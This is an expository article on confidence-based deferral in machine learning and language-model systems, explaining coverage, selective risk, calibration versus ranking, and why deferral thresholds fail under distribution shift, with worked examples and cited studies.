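# Failure of confidence-based deferral under distribution shift

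## What is confidence-based deferral, and what does it take for granted?

Confidence-based deferral divides work between an AI model and something more reliable or more expensive. Each of the model's answers comes with a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is right. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, it defers, either by giving no answer or by passing the input to a larger model or a person.

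*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system of this kind that ran for eight weeks in a company's customer-service division, in a trial on about 5,000 queries a day. The system has four language models, the most expensive costing about 800 times as much to run as the cheapest. A small classifier reads each query and picks the cheapest model likely to handle it. After that model replies, the system measures the model's uncertainty by taking one minus the probability it gave each token (a word or piece of a word) and averaging over the reply. If this average is above a threshold, the system passes the query up to the next model.

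The cheapest model handled 44.2% of queries in the trial and the most expensive 9.7%. Guo and colleagues had set the thresholds on 500 examples per task and model, using a statistical method called conformal risk control. They wanted no more than 5% of queries to end with a model keeping a reply that fell below the quality bar. The rate was 4.8% in the trial, where thresholds were reset weekly, and 4.2% in a simulation. It rose to 8.1% when they tested the system on queries from a different domain.

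### Ten answers, worked by hand

Coverage and selective risk describe any such system. Coverage is the share of inputs the first model answers itself, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines both as averages over an unknown distribution of inputs, but on a finite test set they can be calculated by counting. The table below lists ten invented answers, sorted by confidence. The last two columns give coverage and selective risk if the threshold equals that row's score.

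| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.86 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| 0.81 | no | 50% | 20% |
| 0.72 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.63 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| 0.52 | no | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| 0.25 | no | 100% | 30% |

A threshold of 0.85 accepts four answers, all of them correct. Lowering it to 0.80 adds a fifth answer, which is wrong, so one accepted answer in five is an error. If an operator's risk budget (the highest selective risk they will accept) is 10%, only the 0.85 threshold meets it. The 5% limit in the customer-service system is slightly different because it applies to bad replies as a share of all queries, not just those a model answered. At 50% coverage, 5% of all queries is 10% of the answered ones.

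Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks here, 0.128, and lower is better. A score that ranked all seven right answers above the three wrong ones would reduce it to 0.065, the lowest possible for a model with 70% accuracy on these ten questions. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this perfect ordering as their benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Under it, selective accuracy stays at 100% until coverage equals the model's overall accuracy, then falls. Shuffling the scores at random would give an area of about 0.30.

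### Chow's rule, and what it needs from the score

The curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. The classic way to choose comes from *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957). Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss *L*, deferring incurs a loss *d*, and the system's answer is right with probability *p*. The expected loss from answering is (1 − *p*)*L*, so the system should answer when (1 − *p*)*L* < *d*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − *d*/*L*.

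If a wrong reply to a customer costs $10 and a clerk's time costs $1.50 per deferral, the threshold is 0.85. On the ten answers above, the rule leads to six deferrals and no errors, for a total of $9. Deferring all ten would cost $15, and answering all ten would cost $30.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes nearly the same rule, written as an exam instruction for language models. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score from answering is positive exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of nine points.

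All of this assumes that the score is a real probability. A score with this property is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with confidence 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Chow's rule can work without calibration everywhere, as long as each score falls on the correct side of the deferral threshold. For example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when deferring costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8, so it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the probabilities contain errors, the rule is no longer guaranteed to give the best available trade-off, and proposed using a separate threshold for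 each class.

The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores, a property called ranking. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) makes the same distinction between relative confidence, which selective prediction needs, and absolute confidence, which calibration measures. Neither good ranking nor calibration guarantees the other. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.70 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding what to defer.

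Two changes to the ten answers show the difference. The first moves every score halfway to 1, so that 0.72 becomes 0.86 and 0.40 becomes 0.70. Average confidence rises from 0.70, which matched the model's accuracy, to 0.85. The curve stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. But the old threshold of 0.85 now accepts six answers, one of them wrong, and the total cost is $16, more than if the clerk had handled all ten. Raising the threshold to 0.925 restores the original decisions.

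For the second, we restore the original scores and swap two outcomes, so that the answer at 0.94 is wrong and the one at 0.52 is right. Average confidence still equals accuracy. But the area under the curve rises from 0.128 to 0.287, which is hardly better than random order, and no threshold brings the cost back to $9. The lowest cost is now $13.50, from answering one question and deferring nine. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores does not help either, because the wrong answer stays near the top.

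An operator who works from a risk budget instead of costs still ends up with a threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that minimising cost, maximising coverage under a cap on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected error on an input is below some cut-off. Any score that ranks inputs correctly by expected error is enough to build it. Under Chow's formulation, which minimises cost, the cut-off follows from the costs alone. With a risk budget or a coverage target, it depends on that budget or target and on which inputs arrive and how often. If such a system starts to receive more borderline cases that it only just accepts, selective risk goes up even though each score is still an accurate probability.

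### Abstention, cascades and routers

In the simplest design, the model abstains and the system plays no part in what follows. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes a diagnostic model that leaves an unclear tumour to a radiologist and a credit model that leaves a borderline application to an analyst. Deferring either takes up a person's time or leaves the question unanswered.

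A cascade defers by passing the input to another model. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) studies a two-model cascade that keeps the small model's prediction if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the input to the large model. Cascades predate language models. The Viola–Jones face detector, for example, runs image regions through a chain of increasingly complex classifiers and rejects obvious non-faces early. Deferring helps only on inputs where the larger model does better, so the ideal rule has to take both models into account.

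A router chooses a model before any model has answered. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) explains that this saves model calls, since a cascade runs the small model on every query and a router runs only the model it chooses. The drawback is that the router must choose from the query alone, with no answer to inspect. To train their router, Guo and colleagues ran every training query through all four models, recorded which replies were good enough, and taught a classifier to predict the cheapest adequate model. Their full system puts a cascade behind the router, so a query sent to too weak a model can still be passed to a stronger one.

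### Where the score comes from

For a classifier, the usual score is the probability it gives its top answer, which Kamath and colleagues call MaxProb. This requires no extra computation. Language models produce a probability for each token, so the system has to combine these into one number for the whole reply. The customer-service system does this by averaging them.

Other confidence scores come from running the model more than once on the same question. Kamath and colleagues ran a question-answering model 30 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and averaged the probabilities, which took 30 times the computation. With a language model, one can draw several answers and count how many agree, which also multiplies the computation. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* cites an earlier finding that agreement is a weaker signal on short factual questions answered from memory,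 where token probabilities work better.

A model can also state its confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an outside rule typically has to turn such a statement into a decision to answer or abstain, and instead trains models to make that decision directly, against a target given in the prompt.

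Finally, a second model can learn to predict whether the first one is right. Kamath and colleagues built theirs from only seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities from the question-answering model. They trained it on questions for which they already knew whether that model had answered correctly. A router makes a similar prediction from the query alone.

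### How the inputs can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a system or set its threshold and the data it receives in use. Inputs from the same source as the tuning data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution. The term "distribution shift" covers several different kinds of change.

The inputs may come from a new domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and tests it on slides from another. It also tests models on wildlife photographs from cameras in places not covered in training. The customer-service trial received two kinds of input that were absent from its benchmark, scanned documents with garbled text and messages that referred back to earlier ones. The system passed both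 kinds to larger models.

The mixture of easy and hard inputs can also change while the inputs themselves stay familiar. In one of the WILDS tasks, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. If nine images in ten come from the Americas, its accuracy over the two regions is 53%. With an even split it is 44%, even though no single image has become harder. Deferral can absorb some of this change, but the running cost rises. When Guo and colleagues simulated harder queries, their system's cost rose from 15.9% to 21.4% of the cost of always using the largest model, while quality stayed at 96.3% of that model's. The change of domain, not the harder queries, pushed the system over its error limit.

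Class frequencies can change as well. Suppose a detector was tuned where half of all slides contain a tumour, and it gives a particular slide a 0.90 chance of containing one. At a clinic where only one slide in ten contains a tumour, and where tumours and healthy tissue look the same as before, the correct figure for that slide is 0.50, because the clinic's nine-to-one odds against a tumour cancel the nine-to-one evidence for a tumour in the image.

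New classes are a harder case. A wildlife classifier shown a species missing from its list must still spread its probability over the listed species, so any answer it gives is wrong, regardless of its confidence.

The last kind of change is in the question rather than in the world. A prompt may be worded in a way that was uncommon in training. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which some models may get wrong. The number of answer options can also change. With two options the top probability cannot fall below 0.5, but with ten it can be as low as 0.1, so a threshold of 0.6 is lenient with two options and strict with ten. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) conjectures that this may be why a single threshold on the maximum probability does not carry over between tasks.

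Abstaining models, cascades and routers all assume that the link between score and correctness found on the tuning data also holds in use. Developers choose the threshold by measuring how often answers at each score were right on that data. In use, the system still produces scores but mostly doesn't receive the correct answers, so the rule itself gives no sign when the link has changed. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definitions include the assumption, since they use one fixed distribution for both the training sample and the inputs on which they measure risk and coverage. The 5% limit in the customer-service system also assumes that tuning examples and live queries are statistically interchangeable.

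## Why does a threshold that worked stop working on new inputs?

A threshold stays where the developer set it, but the coverage and selective risk it produces depend on which inputs arrive. Suppose the inputs fall into groups, such as slides from different hospitals. Each group makes up a share *w* of the traffic, and at the current threshold it has its own coverage *c* and selective risk *r*. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define coverage and accuracy within groups in the same way. The overall figures follow by adding up over the groups:

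- overall coverage = the sum of *w* × *c*
- overall selective risk = the sum of *w* × *c* × *r*, divided by the sum of *w* × *c*

In the overall risk, each group of inputs is weighted by its share of the inputs the system answers, not its share of all inputs. Even a very hard group therefore adds little to the overall risk if the system defers most of it.

### Hidden errors and excess deferral

The figures in this example are invented. A system receives 10,000 queries, all of a familiar kind, and answers 70% of them with a selective risk of 5%. Then the traffic changes, and 3,000 of the 10,000 queries are of a new kind. The table shows two possible outcomes. In one, the system answers 60% of the new queries and gets 35% of those answers wrong. In the other, it answers only 20% of them and gets the usual 5% of those answers wrong.

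| | Familiar queries only | New queries, confidence stays high | New queries, confidence drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar queries answered | 7,000 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| New queries answered | – | 1,800 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 350 | 875 | 275 |
| Coverage | 70% | 67% | 55% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Deferral rate | 30% | 33% | 45% |

In the middle column, selective risk has more than doubled, but the operator can see only coverage, which has moved by just three points and could pass for normal weekly variation. The new queries account for 27% of the answers and 72% of the mistakes. Selective risk would exceed a 10% risk budget once new queries made up about 19% of traffic, when coverage would still be 68%.

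The last column shows excess deferral, where the answers are as reliable as before but 50% more queries go to the clerk. The increase is easy to notice but can still be expensive. At the earlier prices of $10 for a wrong answer and $1.50 for a deferral, the original traffic cost $8,000. Hidden errors raise that to $13,700, and excess deferral raises it to $9,500. With these error and deferral counts, hidden errors cost more than excess deferral whenever a wrong answer costs more than twice as much as a deferral.

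The extra deferral is excessive only where the model would have been right often enough to justify answering. If it would have got most of those 2,400 new queries wrong, the clerk should have them. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give the example of lung scans showing COVID-19, which a training set collected before 2019 would not contain. They call such regions of the input space blind spots. If a tenth of the inputs fall in blind spots, a system that abstains on exactly those creates a tenth of the review work that deferring everything would.

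Hidden errors can come from inflated scores or from a broken ranking, and a stricter threshold for the new inputs would fix only the inflated scores. When new and familiar queries are mixed, inflated scores on one group also break the overall ranking. Suppose a score of 0.90 means a 65% chance of being right on new queries, while 0.85 means a 90% chance on familiar ones. Each group may be well ordered internally, but in the combined list the new answers rank above familiar ones that are more likely to be right. Kamath and colleagues found this in question answering, where the model's probability worked well on a single kind of data and poorly on a mixture. Separate thresholds would solve the problem only if the system could tell which group each query came from.

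How far confidence drops on the new inputs largely determines which of the two outcomes occurs. Confidence may not drop far enough for several reasons.

### When none of the options fits

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. The top option gets a probability of 0.94 whether the logits are 4, 1 and 0 or −6, −9 and −10. If low logits for every option indicated that none of them fitted the input, softmax would remove that information.

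Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label applies, not whether any of them does. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains features it uses to tell the two apart.

Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on that task. At the same setting, it accepted more than 92% of inputs from a different task that pairs questions with sentences. This setting is lenient, and a stricter threshold would defer more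 inputs and accept fewer unfamiliar ones.

Raising the threshold to keep out unfamiliar images can also defer many familiar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits and the model's confidence in any one of them is low. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of only about 0.6. AUROC here is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

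Language models have a similar problem with multiple-choice tests. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with "None of the above". Accuracy typically fell by 30–50% across 28 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 90.1% to 60.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the only model whose option probabilities they recorded, the probability of the chosen option fell by only about 0.03 on average. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a letter, so the letter's probability may largely reflect whether it agrees with that reasoning. This could help explain the small drop, but it doesn't make the probability more useful for deciding which questions to defer.

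Training can change this behaviour, but accuracy on other questions may fall. When Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on questions of this kind, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was a wrong option.

### The same lead among more options

Softmax makes the top probability depend on the number of options. Suppose the best option leads every other option by 3 logits. Its probability is 0.95 with two options, 0.87 with four, 0.69 with ten, and 0.29 with fifty. A threshold of 0.85 would keep the first two answers and defer the other two, although the lead is the same in all four cases.

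Adding answer options can lower the model's top score. Some of this drop is justified, since more options give the model more chances to be wrong, but accuracy may not fall at the same rate. If most of the extra options are obviously wrong and the model still gives each a little probability, the top score falls further than accuracy does, and a threshold set on shorter lists defers too often. Moving from long lists to short ones can cause too little deferral.

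Users cannot always see how many options a model is choosing from. In the question-answering task that Kamath and colleagues studied, the answer can be any run of words in a passage, so a 100-word passage has 5,050 possible answers and an 800-word passage has 320,400. They used a second model to predict whether the question-answering model was right, and passage length was among its most useful inputs. They suggest this is because longer passages offer more candidate answers and because typical length differs between domains.

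### What happens far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for one large family of networks, confidence can become arbitrarily high on inputs far from the training data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

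As almost any input is scaled up by a growing factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, meaning that a straight line cannot leave it and come back. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate increases its lead over the others, so softmax confidence in that class approaches 1. With two classes and a lead equal to α, confidence is 0.73 when α is 1, 0.95 when α is 3 and 0.999 when α is 7.

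The theorem applies to piecewise linear networks, which include ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It also requires that no two classes' logits depend on the input in exactly the same way within a linear region, because the gap between them would then stay constant. "Almost any" input excludes only the rare directions in which two classes' logits tie for the fastest growth. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method that divides the logits by a constant, only delays the rise in confidence, which still eventually passes any threshold below 1.

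The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data and requires that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it therefore does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Text cannot be scaled up this way either. To test the effect, they scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a model of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, each of the four models they tested still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the results. High confidence on meaningless images is therefore possible within the valid range, but a hospital or a customer-service desk is unlikely to receive such images.

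Their attempted fix shows that high confidence far from the training data has little to do with realistic shifts. They trained networks to spread their probability evenly over all classes on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 model, this lowered average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263. But average confidence stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble the training data but show other classes.

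### Familiar features with a different meaning

Unfamiliar inputs usually share many features with familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, because nothing in its training had required it to tell them apart. A standard measure of distance from the training data separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Any score calculated from those representations, including the softmax probability, has the same limitation.

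A feature can also remain in the input after it stops being linked to the right answer. Jones and colleagues studied this using chest X-rays and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to use the tube as a sign of the fluid. It may then miss the fluid in patients who have no tube. The diagnosis matters most for these patients, since some of them have not been treated. If the model moves to a clinic that takes its X-rays before treatment, these patients make up a larger share of the cases it sees, and overall selective risk changes as the formula predicts.

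Jones and colleagues examined five such datasets. In one, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background misled it when a bird appeared in the wrong habitat. In another, CelebA, the model had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and it relied on gender. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy in all five datasets but lowered accuracy in CelebA's worst group. This was a failure of ranking, because within that group the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

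Deferring the least confident cases can lower a system's accuracy on the cases it still answers within a group. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. If the group's margins are spread symmetrically and meet a condition on their shape, as a bell curve does, answering only the most confident cases raises accuracy when the group's accuracy without deferral is above 50% and lowers it when that accuracy is below 50%. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on some group, and its margins follow a bell curve centred a quarter of a standard deviation below zero. If the system answers only the most confident third of cases, accuracy on that group drops to 32%.

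Real distributions are less regular, and most of the worst groups in the study showed mixed results instead of a steady decline. On a dataset of sentence pairs, deferral helped the worst group, but less than it helped the others. When average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. The threshold worked as intended overall, but an operator who later received more inputs from the worst group would see a higher error rate than the original average.

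### Post-training and overconfident language models

Post-training is another source of high confidence in language models. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in large amounts of text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models on MMLU before and after post-training, measuring confidence from the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters. The table compares the base models with the post-trained versions in their normal chat format.

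| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose and calibration worsened in every model. Expected calibration error (ECE) increased by about 16 percentage points on average, with about 13 due to post-training and the rest to the chat format. When the models were asked to state their confidence, the post-trained versions were still worse calibrated than the base versions.

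There are several possible explanations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which score answers during post-training, tend to favour confident answers whether or not they are right. They cite other work suggesting that training on human preferences concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of alternatives that might be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames measurement, because developers optimise for accuracy on benchmarks, and most benchmarks reward lucky guesses but not admissions of ignorance.

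A threshold can still work on familiar inputs despite this kind of overconfidence, because a developer who tunes it on the post-trained model's own scores will set it higher. But a developer who replaces a base model with its post-trained version and keeps the old threshold will accept more answers than intended. If most scores are close to 1, the threshold has to be among them, so even a small shift in the scores after tuning moves many inputs across it.

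Even a change of format can shift confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same questions and answers in two formats, with the answer appearing either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When they asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", ratings averaged about 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own. A threshold chosen in one format would therefore be wrong in the other.

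The direction of miscalibration can also change between tasks that look alike. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. A threshold tuned on GSM8K would therefore accept too many wrong answers on OpenMathInstruct-2. Tuning it on OpenMathInstruct-2 instead would cause too many deferrals on GSM8K.

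### Confidence usually falls, but accuracy falls further

Networks are usually less confident on strange inputs than on familiar ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets with different kinds of shift. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main model's predictions came to a single fixed output, which was roughly the best possible prediction without using the input. For a classifier, this output is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the top probability therefore drifts towards 0.1.

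Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signal inside the network. Training makes each layer respond strongly to a narrow set of patterns. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants built into the network dominate the output. This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which applies to inputs scaled up without limit. An unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the same range as a familiar one but matches the learned patterns less well.

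One exception was images deliberately altered to fool a model, which produced a stronger signal than ordinary images. Kang and colleagues found another when they added a certain kind of speckled noise to photographs of faces for a model that estimates age. The more noise they added, the higher the model's age estimates were. They suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, which would make this another case of a familiar feature with a different meaning.

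When one class is much more common than the others, a model that drifts towards the average on unfamiliar inputs can also be confident. If 95% of the slides in a training set are healthy, a model that predicts the class frequencies will call a strange slide healthy with a confidence of 0.95, which passes a threshold of 0.85. Kang and colleagues used the same drift to make a model abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible action, with one point for a correct label, minus four for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a model that predicts these averages will abstain. Their model abstained increasingly often as they added noise.

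More often, confidence falls too little on new inputs. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model was 91% accurate on its own test images, with an average confidence of 0.949. On images of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, its average confidence fell only to 0.800. Kamath and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in question answering, where confidence was lower on unfamiliar questions but still too high for the model's accuracy on them.

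People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. They become more overconfident as tasks get harder, and are often underconfident on easy ones. This can happen without vanity or wishful thinking, because if confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, it will fall less than accuracy does when a task gets harder.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025 (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). Across all the tests, the models averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from US life tables. For the one-year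 range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident on the easier versions.

The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence increased for each unit of difficulty, where 0 means that confidence falls as much as achievable accuracy and 1 means that it does not fall at all. The average was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five models marketed for reasoning. When a harder task lowers achievable accuracy by 10 points, confidence therefore falls by an average of roughly 3 points in the chat models and 8 in the reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had the highest value, 0.996.

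That is encouraging for newer systems, but the task was favourable. The question stated the range, so a model could infer that a one-year target was harder to hit than a twenty-year one. An X-ray from an untreated patient doesn't indicate that the case is harder, and the missing chest tube may be what makes the model confident that the patient is well.

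## How much do models that abstain lose on unfamiliar data?

When its inputs change, a model that abstains usually gets more answers wrong, and its confidence may also separate right answers from wrong ones less well. Kamath and colleagues measured how much coverage a model loses as a result. They trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. Some of these datasets used news articles or web snippets as passages, and one required several steps of reasoning.

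BERT was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions and 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets, or about 60% of the average mixture. The table shows the share of the mixture it could answer while keeping those answers 80% or 90% accurate. The correctness predictor is the second model described earlier, which uses two lengths and five probabilities to predict whether BERT's answer is correct.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
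|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability (MaxProb) | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Correctness predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Correctness predictor also trained on a different outside dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The bottom row follows from accuracy alone. With 60% of the answers right, a perfect ranker accepts all of those and then adds wrong answers until they make up a fifth of the accepted answers, giving a coverage of 60/0.8 = 75%. On SQuAD alone, the model would meet the 80% target without deferring any questions. So of the 52 points of coverage that MaxProb loses on the mixture, 25 come from lower accuracy and 27 from imperfect ranking. At the 90% target, imperfect ranking accounts for about 46 points of lost coverage.

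These figures assume the best threshold for the test questions. An operator has to choose a threshold in advance, and one chosen on SQuAD can also lead to more errors than the risk budget allows.

### Why a mixture is harder than either part

When MaxProb was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others. A difference like this mainly harms the ranking when the sources are mixed. Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions from none to all. MaxProb did about as well as the correctness predictor at both extremes and clearly worse in between.

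Most of the correct answers lost were to familiar questions. At the 80% target, MaxProb answered about 2,400 of the 4,000 SQuAD questions with 92% accuracy, and about 1,500 of the 4,000 outside questions with 58% accuracy. The outside questions accounted for more than three quarters of the mistakes. The better correctness predictor answered about as many outside questions but roughly 3,000 SQuAD questions. With MaxProb, a threshold strict enough to limit errors on unfamiliar questions also excludes many familiar questions that the model would have answered correctly.

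Grading accounts for part of the difference between 80% and 45%. SQuAD's test questions accept several versions of an answer, while its training questions accept only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one version in testing too, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident elsewhere. They also examined 100 highly confident mistakes on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and found that 62 were acceptable alternatives or copied slightly different words from the passage than the expected answer did. The model's real accuracy on unfamiliar questions was therefore somewhat higher than its score.

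### What the correctness predictor could and could not do

The outside dataset used to train the correctness predictor always differed from the one in the test. Training on it helped most when the two were similar. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped on the other, but training on other datasets didn't help much on HotpotQA, the one that needs several steps of reasoning. Without passage length as an input, the predictor's coverage at the 80% target fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

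Kamath and colleagues also trained BERT itself on the outside questions and used MaxProb, which gave 51.8%. The slower score described earlier, which averages BERT's probabilities over 30 runs, gave 57.5% without any outside data. Adding the predictor raised this to 60.0%, still 15 points below perfect ranking.

Refusing every outside question would be worse than using the correctness predictor. A system that did this perfectly would answer 50% of the mixture with 81% accuracy. The correctness predictor answered more because BERT gets many of the outside questions right. Kamath and colleagues trained a detector to recognise outside questions and used its output as the confidence score, but coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%.

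### Measuring the gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a system with perfect ranking at each coverage by subtracting the accuracy of the answers the system accepts from the accuracy that perfect ranking would give. In the earlier example of ten answers, perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy at 50% coverage and the actual ranking gives 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The average gap over all coverages is the excess AURC, which is 0.128 − 0.065 = 0.063 for those ten answers.

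They give an upper bound on the gap, made up of five terms:

- noise in the data, where the input does not settle the answer and no score can predict which guesses will be right
- the limits of the model, which may be too simple for the task
- ranking error, from accepting the wrong inputs first
- sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of test examples
- a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift

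The difference between the training and test data, measured using the family of models in use, sets an upper limit on the part of the remainder due to shift. A large shift therefore allows a large gap but doesn't guarantee one. The terms also overlap, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge. For example, using a more capable model may improve both the answers and the ranking. The list is therefore more useful for finding possible causes than for calculating how much each one contributed to a measured loss.

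CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five severities. When image classifiers were tested on it, the accuracy–coverage curve fell further below its ideal as severity increased. The gap also widened on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, when the slides came from a hospital outside the training set.

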